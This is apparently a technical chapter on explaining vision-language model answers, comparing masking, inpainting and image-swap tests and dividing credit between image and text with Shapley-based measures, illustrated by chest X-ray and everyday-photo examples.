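A model may respond to the strange appearance of a black rectangle in an image as well as to the missing evidence. One example in *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) asks what type of container is hanging from a fishing hook. Masking a region disrupted the reasoning of every model, and two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, also hallucinated. These models are now old, but the problem matters for any score based on text similarity, because an answer full of invented details is very different from the original and the masked region would receive a lot of credit.

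Xiong and colleagues tested whether masking alone could explain the effect. They blacked out the region MedFocus had selected and, separately, a control box of the same size on the opposite side of the image's centre. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the selected region hidden and 0.57 with the control box hidden. They conclude that the effect comes from the evidence in the region, not from masking itself.

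This is reasonable evidence, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Out of 15 candidate regions, MedFocus selects the one whose removal changes the answer most, so it would tend to beat an arbitrary box even if the differences between regions were due to chance. There is also a bias in the other direction, because when the selected region is one lung, the control box falls largely on the other lung, which may show signs of the same disease. A fairer test would select the region using one set of runs, for example with blur, and measure its effect on another set.

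Models' answers can also change too little when evidence is removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) took yes/no questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the relevant object. The models' preference for "yes" weakened but remained clear, and it was still stronger than when they had no image. Either the remaining context or the shape of the blacked-out area suggested the object.

Even after a clean removal, a model may answer as if the part were still there. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models pictures of familiar objects with an expected part removed. The models often reported that the part was there. In some cases they explained the gap as the result of framing or something blocking the view, or described features of the missing part. The test set is small, and Guo and colleagues don't claim to know how common the problem is.

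Removing such a part would barely change the answer, but as with the film in the X-ray example, the model may still use the part when it is visible.

A simple check is to ask the model whether it still detects the removed object. To filter its test images, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes one object per photo, fills in the background, and checks whether the model still detects the object from context alone. If it does, a small change in the answer may only mean that the model guessed what was missing.

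### Silhouettes and neighbours

Suppose the investigator blacks out the heart along its outline and asks the model again whether the heart is enlarged. The blacked-out area has the heart's shape and width, so the model can still answer. A rectangular box hides the outline but also covers some of the lungs, so the investigator can't tell whether a change in the answer comes from hiding the heart or the lungs.

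Goldshmidt compared both kinds of mask with a third, which covers the object's box but leaves any other detected objects inside the box visible. PixelSHAP then ranked the objects in each image. The table shows how often the object needed to answer the question came first, in percent:

| Model | Exact outline | Plain box | Box that spares neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
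| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

The box that spares neighbours did best on all four models, though its lead on LLaVA is smaller than the standard error. Goldshmidt reports that the masks generally ranked in the same order, with the exact outline ahead of the plain box. On Llama, however, the plain box beat the exact outline, and it put the right object among the top two more often than the box that spares neighbours did (75.4% against 70.0%).

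On GPT-4o, the plain box changed the answers most but found the right object least often, so the size of the change would have been a poor basis for choosing a mask. Similarity to the original answer fell by 30.3 points when the plain box hid the top-ranked object, compared with 27.6 for the box that spares neighbours and 24.8 for the exact outline. A plain box can hide more than the object it is meant to test. For example, if a question asks about the breed of a dog on a man's lap, a box around the man also hides the dog, so the answer changes a lot and the change is wrongly attributed to the man.

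Sparing the neighbours can leave clues about the hidden object. If a hand is holding a cup and the mask hides only the cup, the curled fingers still suggest that the hand is holding something. The mask also can't spare objects that the detector missed.

### Why realistic edits lost to black boxes

Realistic edits ought to avoid both problems, since they leave neither a black hole nor a silhouette. Xiong and colleagues tested this by running MedFocus with black pixels and with RadEdit, an image editor for chest X-rays that they told to fill each region with healthy tissue. They tried both with boxes and with exact outlines. This table gives the IoU with the experts' boxes, and in brackets the recall, the share of the experts' area that MedFocus covered:

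| Area replaced | Black pixels | Realistic inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 37.9 (77.7) | 32.3 (64.8) |
| Exact outline | 33.8 (69.7) | 32.7 (65.0) |

Covering regions with black boxes worked best, even though the researchers had selected the test cases with the same editor, which should have favoured realistic edits. Xiong and colleagues explain that a box removes enough of the surroundings to give a cleaner signal. This fits the table, where a box improves on an outline only when the region is filled with black pixels. An editor replaces whatever it removes with new tissue, so editing a larger area doesn't necessarily remove more information.

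The advantage is almost entirely in recall. Precision, the share of the selected area that is inside the experts' boxes, was between 43.6% and 45.4% in all four versions. This suggests that black boxes led MedFocus to select larger regions. A black box over both lungs removes the finding along with the healthy tissue, the ribs and the borders of the chest, so it can sharply lower the probability of the answer. A realistic edit changes much less of the image. Selecting large regions raises the score when the experts' boxes are large, but the model may have relied on a small spot inside the box.

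MedFocus might also pick the wrong region if the edits are poor. The editor adapts the new tissue to the rest of the film, so it could leave traces of the disease or bring some back, and the answer would then change too little.

Edits can also add misleading evidence. On a smaller set of cases, Xiong and colleagues had the editor draw a disease other than the one in the question in each region, such as air around the lung when the question was about a collapsed part of the lung. IoU was 32.2, compared with 41.1 for healthy tissue and 45.6 for black pixels. A model that answers "yes" to anything abnormal would still answer "yes" after such an edit.

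These results support using black boxes to find large anatomical regions on chest X-rays with small open-weight models. They don't show that black boxes are better in general, and Goldshmidt's results for plain boxes suggest they aren't where objects overlap. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, considers both the masked region and the style of replacement when interpreting each drop in performance, which also makes sense for questions about images. If the heart ranks first with black pixels, blur and inpainting, the choice of replacement probably doesn't explain the ranking. But if it ranks first only with black pixels, the investigator should look at the altered X-rays and the new answers before concluding that the model relied on the heart.

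Some questions require a realistic edit, regardless of its IoU. A doctor may want to know whether the model would have answered "no" if the heart had been a normal size. Hiding the heart can't settle this, because the model might then give either answer. The investigator has to replace the heart with one of normal size and leave the rest of the film unchanged.

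## Dividing credit between the image and the text

The X-ray example began with only two parts, the film and the note, and four runs covered every combination. Those runs also give the interaction between the image and the text, which leave-one-out effects and Shapley values do not isolate.

### Three effects from four runs

Hasić and colleagues split the change in the score into an image effect, a text effect and an interaction:

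$$\Phi_I = v(\{I\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad \Phi_T = v(\{T\}) - v(\emptyset),$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = \bigl[v(\{I,T\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] - \Phi_I - \Phi_T.$$

The image effect and the text effect are what each input adds without the other. The interaction is the rest of the change from having neither input to having both, so the three terms always sum to $v(\{I,T\}) - v(\emptyset)$.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "yes", with these invented values:

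| Inputs kept | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.12 |
| film only | 1 | 0.73 |
| note only | 0 | 0.50 |
| film and note | 2 | 0.88 |

The image effect is 1 − (−2) = 3 and the text effect is 0 − (−2) = 2. The full change is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the interaction is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Together, the film and the note add 1 less than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values are 2.5 for the film and 1.5 for the note, because each value includes half of the interaction. The leave-one-out effects are 2 and 1, because each includes the whole interaction.

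Redundancy is the case in which these measures disagree most. If the log-odds are 2 whenever the model has either input and −2 when it has neither, removing one input changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. Both Shapley values are 2. But Shapley values have a blind spot of their own, as this comparison of three invented models shows:

| How the model uses the inputs | Neither | Film only | Note only | Both | Separate effects | Interaction | Leave-one-out effects | Shapley values |
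|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 and 4 | −4 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Each adds its own share | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| It needs both | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three models, although a hospital would treat the models very differently. If someone forgets to attach the film, the model that can use either input still answers "yes", while the model that needs both does not. Reporting the interaction separately is therefore better, and it requires no extra runs.

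The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the film and the note each raise the log-odds by 3, from −2 to 1, and together raise them by 6, to 4, so there is no interaction in log-odds. In probabilities, the four values are 0.12, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.36, only because a probability cannot rise above 1. A negative interaction in probabilities close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are redundant.

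### MM-SHAP and what absolute values hide

MM-SHAP starts from smaller parts and adds up their absolute Shapley values. If $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of word or patch $j$, Parcalabescu and Frank define the shares of the text and the image as

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}, \qquad \text{V-SHAP} = 1 - \text{T-SHAP}.$$

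Taking absolute values shows whether a part of the input is active, whichever way it pushes the prediction. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it discards the direction of the effect, which matters when explaining a particular answer.

Percentage shares of credit leave out information, including whether an input supported or opposed the answer. Suppose the note mentions an enlarged heart, the film shows a normal one, and the model answers "yes". If the Shapley values for the note's words are all positive and sum to 3, and those for the film's patches are all negative and sum to −1, the image gets 25% of the credit. It would also get 25% if its patches' values were all positive and summed to 1. A doctor would want to know which case applies, because in the first the model overrode the film.

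Effects can also cancel within an input. If half of the film raises the score by 1.5 and the other half lowers it by 1.5, the film has no net effect. With a total of 1 for the note, MM-SHAP still gives the film 75% of the credit. MM-SHAP also reports only each input's share, so an answer that barely depends on either input can have the same shares as one that depends heavily on both. If the input is divided into just the film and the note, MM-SHAP gives the same equal split to a model that can use either one and a model that needs both, because it starts from Shapley values.

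### Does text outweigh images?

In their original tests, Parcalabescu and Frank found no general preference for text. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match, was balanced. LXMERT relied more on the image, and versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. All of these models are encoders, which score or classify their input instead of writing an answer word by word.

The results were different for decoders, the kind of model that writes text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tested four decoders with 7 billion parameters on questions about photos. Text received 85% to 97% of the credit for the models' answers. Its share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for their explanations, and the drop was larger when the models reasoned before answering than when they explained afterwards.

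The text in these figures included the question. If the investigator masks the words of "What colour is the horse?", the model has nothing to answer, so the question is bound to get a lot of credit. A text share of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the model could have answered without the photo. BakLLaVA, one of the four models, had a text share of 87% and uses the same architecture as LLaVA-1.5. When *Seeing without Looking* removed the image from yes/no questions about objects, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 94% to 50%, no better than guessing.

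The way Parcalabescu and Frank handle longer answers also affects the shares. For each output token $t$, they divide the Shapley value of every input part by the sum of the absolute values for that token:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}.$$

They average these ratios over the answer and then take absolute values. The division makes an output token that hardly depends on the input count as much as one that depends on it heavily. A patch that supports one token and opposes the next can also have an average near zero, even though it affected both.

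*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) later found the same tendency with a different method. The study tested ten models, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on video, audio and text. GPT-4o-mini cannot process sound, so it received a written description of the audio. In each example, all three inputs presented the same thing, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar, and the model had to answer a question about it. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about something else, which gave eight combinations including the original.

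This design deliberately makes the inputs redundant. People recognised the subject 94.5% of the time from the real videos alone, 94.4% from the text alone and 93.1% from the audio alone. But replacing only the text lowered the models' accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the audio. Accuracy was 79.6% when only the text was still correct and 68.7% when only the video was.

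This is reasonable evidence that text outweighed video when the two disagreed. It is not an exact replication of the 2024 result, because a model that sides with the text in a conflict may still use the video when the two agree. Al Nazi and colleagues also acknowledge that their text may have been richer than the other inputs. A sentence that names a barking dog is an easy clue for a language model, even if people recognise the video just as well.

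Their Shapley values are harder to interpret. Audio had a negative value for seven of the ten models, which they describe as a sign that it was actively harmful. But part of this apparent harm could come from the scoring rule, because the correct response changes between runs. When all three inputs are wrong, the correct response is nearly always to abstain, so a model that abstains often starts with a high score. When the researchers restore the audio, the correct response becomes the factual answer, and a model that still abstains scores lower.

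### Measures for a dataset and measures for one answer

Some of the best-known measures are about a model's accuracy on a whole dataset and cannot explain a single answer. A simple version compares accuracy with and without the image:

$$V = \text{Acc}(\text{image}, \text{text}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text}).$$

Parcalabescu and Frank object that $V$ can fail to show that a model used the image when its answer is wrong. If a model relies on the film but misreads it, its answer is wrong with the film and may well be wrong without it, in which case $V$ is zero. A hospital comparing products may still care about $V$, because a model that gains no accuracy from films is of little use for reading them. But the hospital can't use $V$ to explain why the model said "yes" about one patient.

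Perceptual Score (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) is a related measure. It shuffles one input among the examples in a dataset and measures how much performance falls.

EMAP, which Hessel and Lee introduced in 2020, tests whether a model's accuracy depends on combining the image and the text. It removes the interaction mathematically. For image $i$ and text $t$, it replaces the model's score $f(i,t)$ with

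$$\hat f(i,t) = \overline{f(i,\cdot)} + \overline{f(\cdot,t)} - \overline{f},$$

where the terms are the average score for this image with every text, the average for this text with every image, and the average over all pairs. If accuracy stays the same, the model gained nothing from its interactions on that dataset. Suppose a model scores 2 when a caption matches its photo and −2 when it doesn't. With two photos and their two captions, every average is zero, so every replacement score is zero and the model can no longer tell matches from mismatches. Its accuracy depended entirely on the interaction.

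InterSHAP is closer to the calculation at the start of this section. Hasić and colleagues describe it as separating the contributions of the inputs from their interaction, either for one prediction or for a dataset.

| Measure | Question it answers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Score | How much does performance fall when the images or texts are shuffled? | Dataset |
| EMAP | How much accuracy comes from combining the image and the text? | Dataset |
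| InterSHAP | How much of the output comes from each input, and how much from their interaction? | One answer or a dataset |
| MM-SHAP | How is the total size of the effects of patches and words divided between the inputs? | One answer, or an average over a dataset |

A model can score very differently on these measures without contradiction. For example, a model that can use either the film or the note has a large negative interaction, but removing the image may not change its accuracy at all.

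### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

All of these measures need something to stand in for the missing image or text. In August 2026, Hasić and colleagues proposed using realistic edits that change the model's answer. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), works as follows:

1. The investigator runs the model on the original image and text, and keeps the chosen option fixed as the one to explain.
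2. Two generative models propose edits. One alters the image, either as a whole or within a small window, and the other replaces lines or sentences of the text with plausible alternatives. CMA favours edits that make the chosen option less likely.
3. CMA accepts an edited pair if the model now prefers another option, and still does so after several slightly different reconstructions of the edited image. If no pair passes, it uses the one with the lowest score and marks the search as unsuccessful.
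4. For each retained pair, the investigator scores the four combinations of original and edited inputs.
5. The investigator averages the four scores over the retained pairs and calculates the image effect, the text effect and the interaction, with their signs.

If $x'^I_r$ and $x'^T_r$ are the edited image and text in pair $r$, and $\ell$ is the log-odds of the original option, the four scores are

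$$v_r(\{I,T\}) = \ell(x^I, x^T), \qquad v_r(\{I\}) = \ell(x^I, x'^T_r),$$

$$v_r(\{T\}) = \ell(x'^I_r, x^T), \qquad v_r(\emptyset) = \ell(x'^I_r, x'^T_r).$$

For the X-ray, an edited pair might be a film showing a normal-sized heart and a note that reads "heart size normal". If the four log-odds are 2, 1, 0 and −2, as in the first example, the effects are again 3, 2 and −1. Hasić and colleagues also convert the effects into shares of the sum of their absolute values, here 50%, 33% and 17%. These shares, like MM-SHAP's, omit the signs, so they should accompany the signed effects.

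The numbers are the same as before, but $v(\{I\})$ is now the score for the film together with a note that contradicts it, rather than for the film alone. With blank references, the model that can use either input scores 2 for the film alone and 2 for the note alone, and its interaction is −4. With contradictory references, it might be undecided in both mixed cases and score 0. The film and the note would then each have an effect of 2, with no interaction. Because a contradictory reference can hide redundancy, an investigator looking for it should use blank or missing inputs as well.

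The search can also determine the result, because it can change both inputs but doesn't have to. If it changes the answer by editing only the note, the original and "edited" films are identical, so the image effect and the interaction are exactly zero for that pair, however much the model relies on the film. Hasić and colleagues mention a related imbalance, in which the model's scores guide both the proposal and the selection of text edits but only the selection of image edits. This can affect the references the search finds.

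For their API experiment, Hasić and colleagues applied CMA to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, using 47 dermatology cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had an image, a written description and five possible answers. They divided the cases into three groups by the length of the description and calculated the average shares:

| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
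| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

The text share rose from 29.8% to 52.7% as the descriptions became longer. This is consistent with the model using the extra information, and it shows that text doesn't always outweigh the image. Hasić and colleagues conclude that CMA measured the shift correctly, but the evidence is fairly weak because nobody knows the true shares. The rank correlation between length and text share was only 0.36. The groups also contained different cases, and those with long descriptions may have had less informative images. A longer description gives the search more sentences to edit, which could raise the text share even if the model used the image in the same way. A better test would be to shorten each case's description and repeat the analysis.

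The interaction between the image and the description accounted for 28% to 39% of the credit in each group. These shares use absolute values, so they don't show whether the image and the description gave the same information or whether the model needed both.

CMA correctly identified the dominant input in classifiers built to depend on one input, and it detected most planted shortcuts, but the models tested were much simpler than a commercial one. It is also slow, taking 45 to 71 seconds of generation per case on one GPU. Hasić and colleagues suggest using it for audits rather than while people wait for an answer.

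### Removing the image, or the object in question

*Seeing without Looking* shows how much the result depends on what the investigator removes. Seven open models answered yes/no questions about whether an object was in a photo. Their accuracy was 94 to 98% with the full photo and 50 to 57% without any photo, so they clearly needed the image. But when the researchers blacked out 75% of the photo, accuracy was still 76 to 81%.

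For the questions whose correct answer was "yes", the researchers also targeted the object alone. They blacked out its exact outline or a box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with an unrelated object. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for five of the models:

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
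| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

*Seeing without Looking* concludes that the models' use of visual evidence is shallow. But a "yes" after a baseball glove is blacked out isn't necessarily a mistake about the original photo, because the scene still suggests a glove and one could be behind the black area. Replacing the object makes this guess less reasonable, and it lowered the rate of "yes" answers the most for every model in the table. Some of the apparent insensitivity to black boxes may therefore be reasonable guessing. The "yes" answers that remained after replacement, up to 63%, are harder to justify, unless the generated images still contained traces of the object.

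*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that swaps the whole X-ray. The researchers asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes/no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray once with one from another patient who had the same label for that finding, and once with one from a patient who had the opposite label. If a model reads X-rays correctly, its answer should stay the same in the first case and change in the second.

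The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that changed. The vision-only system is a simple classifier that receives the film and no text:

| System | Same-label film | Opposite-label film | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
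| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision-only system | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

(Gemma's difference is slightly smaller than the two columns suggest, because it declined some questions and the three figures cover slightly different cases.)

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, said "yes" whenever it gave an answer, regardless of which X-ray it was shown. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the X-ray was replaced by one with the same label as when it was replaced by one with the opposite label. Lotfinia and colleagues classify Mistral as "unstable" and the other four systems as image users. All the classifications were the same on a second set of X-rays.

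The difference column measures skill as well as image use. Lotfinia and colleagues show that the difference equals the sensitivity plus the specificity of the answers to the new films, minus 1. A model that uses every film but misreads half of them would score about zero. Even the vision-only system, which receives only the film, scored just 41.8. A low difference therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the image. Mistral's answers changed, so they must have depended on something in the films.

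Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much a model used the image. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received only the question, answered 55.3% of questions correctly, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On a group of questions in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points, mostly because it nearly always answered "yes". On the questions that required the film, Gemma was ahead by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases.

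The study also shows why removing the film can be less informative than replacing it with another image. Without a film, Gemma refused to answer any question about a finding, so there was no "yes" or "no" to compare. When the researchers showed it a photo of a cat instead, it usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen never answered "yes" when random noise replaced the film, so it lost every correct "yes" answer. With no film at all, it gave the same answer in 64.3% of the cases it had originally got right, which on its own might suggest that it rarely needed the film. The text effect and the language prior can thus change considerably with the reference input, even for the same model and question.

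### When the model reasons first

If a model reasons before it answers, the image's influence can change from one sentence to the next. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tracked the confidence of 18 models over the course of their written reasoning. To apply this idea to the film, an investigator can cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measure the probability of "yes" at that point, with and without the film. With invented numbers, the result might be:

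| Reasoning so far | With the film | Without the film | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "The heart looks wide." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "It takes up more than half the width of the chest." | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

By the last row, the film has become redundant with the model's own words.

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that the image's influence was concentrated early in the response and that later reasoning relied increasingly on text. This finding is based on attention and on interventions in models' internal processing. The paper concludes that a model doesn't always need the entire image throughout its reasoning.

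An investigator can include the earlier influence by calculating the image effect, the text effect and the interaction, all in log-probability, for every word of the original response and summing each across the words. In the example, the film would then get credit for "wide" and "more than half" as well as for its small direct effect on "yes".

### Unused or redundant?

Suppose the investigator removes the film and the answer doesn't change. At least three kinds of model would give this result, as these invented log-odds show:

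| How the model behaves | Neither | Film only | Note only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never uses the film | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| It can use either the film or the note | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It always says "yes" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, removing the film leaves the log-odds at 2. The rows differ in the other two runs, one with the film alone and one with neither input. If the score for the film alone is well above the score for neither input, the film can support the answer, and the note makes it redundant. If both scores are low, the film can't support the answer on its own. If both are high, as they would be for LLaVA-Med, neither input is needed.

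The run with neither input is easy to overlook, especially with text-only access. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) credits an input if the model gives the same answer from that input alone as from both together. This correctly credits both inputs when either alone is enough, but it would also credit both for a model that always says "yes", even though neither affects the answer.

The same problem arises within an image. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding, only 6.3% of the vision-only system's correct answers changed. Since this system has no text, it must have based the unchanged answers on evidence elsewhere in the image, either other signs of the disease or something that merely tends to accompany it. For an enlarged heart, blacking out the marked region changed 48.0% of Gemma's correct answers, 3.0% of Qwen's and 1.0% of the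 vision-only system's.

In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had drawn more than one box for the finding, but the researchers hid only one, leaving other evidence visible. In cases with a single box, hiding it changed 37.6% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 29.8% overall, as one would expect if Gemma had been using the other boxes. Qwen's rate was lower in single-box cases (13.3%) than overall (17.5%), so extra boxes can't be the only reason for unchanged answers. The cases also differed in their findings, which may explain some of these differences.

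Swapping the film provides evidence that removing it can't. The investigator keeps the note, which mentions an enlarged heart, and replaces the film with one from a healthy patient. If the answer changes to "no", but stays "yes" with a different film of an enlarged heart, the model uses the film even when it has a note. If the answer stays "yes" with the healthy film, the note outweighs the film when they conflict, but the film may still have made the model more confident when they agreed. With scored access, the investigator can check whether the swap lowered the log-odds of "yes".

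Neither test can show which input produced the original "yes" if the model can use both. A doctor who wants a second opinion on the film can avoid this problem by leaving the note out of the request.

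## Scoring individual regions and words with Shapley values and fitted models

To find which part of the film or note led the model to answer "yes", the investigator has to divide the film into regions and the note into words or sentences, then score each one, because measures for the whole film and the whole note can't show this. Running the model on every combination of these parts is rarely practical, so most methods run a small sample of combinations and make assumptions about the others.

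### PixelSHAP

PixelSHAP scores the objects in an image and works with text-only access. Goldshmidt describes these steps:

1. A detection model, GroundingDINO, finds the objects, and a segmentation model, SAM, traces their outlines.
2. The investigator masks some of the objects and keeps the others, along with the background.
3. The vision-language model answers the original question about the altered image.
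4. The embedding similarity between the new answer and the original one serves as $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of objects still visible.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 with different sets, the investigator estimates each object's Shapley value.

The sample starts with each object masked on its own and then adds some random combinations. According to Goldshmidt, this takes only slightly more queries than there are objects. The average time per image was 17 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 74 seconds for Llama 3.2 11B Vision. Cafagna and colleagues had already combined Shapley values with caption similarity in 2023.

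Goldshmidt tested how often PixelSHAP found the object that GPT-4o had named for each question. The table shows how often that object came first or among the top three, in percent, using the mask that spares neighbouring objects. The last two rows are simple rules that don't use a model at all:

| Model or rule | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5 | 89.2 |
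| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.8 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 52.7 | 86.7 |
| Objects closest to the centre | 37.5 | 75.9 |
| Largest objects | 22.7 | 61.1 |

PixelSHAP beat both rules on every model. Its lead over the central-object rule was 12 percentage points for LLaVA, 15 for Llama, and between 23 and 30 for GPT-4o and Gemini, although Goldshmidt reports 23 to 30 for all models. For the top three, the lead was 7 to 13 points.

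A more serious problem is that GPT-4o set the ground truth by naming the object a model should need to answer the question, which may not be the object a particular model used. For example, if LLaVA were asked the colour of a cup and answered "white" because most cups in its training data were white, a faithful attribution would give the cup little credit, and this test would count that as an error.

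The same problem affects the comparison between models. Goldshmidt interprets the higher scores for GPT-4o and Gemini as a sign that more capable models focus more precisely on the relevant objects. The gap could also arise because PixelSHAP works less well on LLaVA and Llama, for example if their answers change more when any object disappears, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

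Goldshmidt also shows examples in which the top-ranked objects in a photo changed with the question. This is weak but useful evidence, because a method that only picked out conspicuous objects would give the same ranking for every question.

### A worked example with three objects

Suppose a photo shows a man and a woman at a table with a cup. Asked what is happening, the model answers, "A couple is having coffee together." The investigator masks every combination of the three objects and gets these invented similarities to the original answer:

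| Objects visible | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| None, or any one object | 0.4 |
| Man and cup, or woman and cup | 0.4 |
| Man and woman | 0.8 |
| All three | 1.0 |

The model mentions a couple only if both people are visible, and it mentions coffee only if the cup is visible too. The lowest value is 0.4 instead of 0 because even quite different answers about the same scene are somewhat similar.

The three objects could return in six orders. The man adds nothing in the three orders where he returns before the woman. In the other three he adds 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so his Shapley value is 1.6 / 6 = 0.267. The woman's value is the same. The cup adds 0.2 in the two orders where it returns last and nothing in the others, so its value is 0.4 / 6 = 0.067. The three values sum to 0.6, the full change from 0.4 to 1.0.

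The leave-one-out effects are 0.6 for the man, 0.6 for the woman and 0.2 for the cup. They sum to 1.4, although the total to divide among them is only 0.6. Removing either person lowers the score to 0.4, so each is credited with the entire 0.6.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- The values sum to the full change in the score.
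- Two parts that always add the same amount get the same value.
- A part that never changes the score gets zero.
- If the score is the sum of two other scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Leave-one-out effects satisfy all except the first, because their sum can be too large, as it is for the couple, or too small, as it was for the film and the note.

### Masking one object at a time

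PixelSHAP's small number of queries depends on leave-one-out approximating Shapley values well. Goldshmidt says masking each object independently achieves a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. But that figure comes from TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt's earlier method for text prompts, so it isn't evidence about images.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are the right size. In the example, the leave-one-out effects have a correlation of 1 with the Shapley values, so they give the right ranking, but they sum to more than twice the correct total.

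It can also get the ranking wrong. Suppose the question is whether anyone is at the table, and either person is enough for the model to say so. The score is 0.4 with no objects, rises by 0.5 if at least one person is visible, and rises by another 0.1 if the cup is visible:

| Measure | Man | Woman | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

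The correlation is now −1, and the cup ranks first although it matters least. Such cases could easily go unnoticed in an average correlation of 92% over many inputs. They may be common in street scenes, where several pedestrians or cars can support the same answer.

The investigator can correct the scores in this example by adding runs in which only one object is visible. These runs measure what each object adds when it is restored first, while leave-one-out measures what it adds when it is restored last. Averaging the two for each object gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, which are the exact Shapley values. For the couple having coffee, the averages are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, slightly above the exact values of 0.267, 0.267 and 0.067. The average is exact whenever no effect depends on three or more objects together, but the mention of coffee depends on all three.

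With 10 objects, this takes 22 runs, compared with 11 for leave-one-out and 1,024 for every combination. The drawback is that an image with 9 of its 10 objects masked looks very unusual.

### Sampling orders and weighting sets

A more general approach is to restore the parts in a few random orders and average what each part adds. Patel and colleagues also describe a version that pairs each random order with its reverse to make the estimates less variable. In the example of the couple, restoring the man, then the woman, then the cup adds 0, 0.4 and 0.2. In reverse order, the man adds 0.6 and the others add nothing. The averages are 0.3 for the man, 0.2 for the woman and 0.1 for the cup.

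These estimates sum to the correct 0.6, as would estimates from any other order, because the amounts added in each order always sum to the full change. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the investigator has sampled enough orders. Here the man and the woman still have different scores, although their roles are identical. A better check is to repeat the procedure with new random orders and see how much the scores change.

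Kernel SHAP, which Cafagna and colleagues use, estimates the Shapley values by fitting a linear model,

$$v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,$$

in which a set of $s$ parts out of $n$ has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\, (n-s)}.$$

The fit has to match the scores for the empty and the full set exactly. Sets that are nearly empty or nearly full have the largest weights. With 11 parts, a set of one part has 126 times the weight of a set of five. Cafagna and colleagues therefore run the sets with the largest weights first, and their errors were orders of magnitude smaller than with random sampling. They tested this with half, a quarter and an eighth of all possible sets, but an investigator with 64 patches can run only a tiny fraction of the sets, so the results may not carry over.

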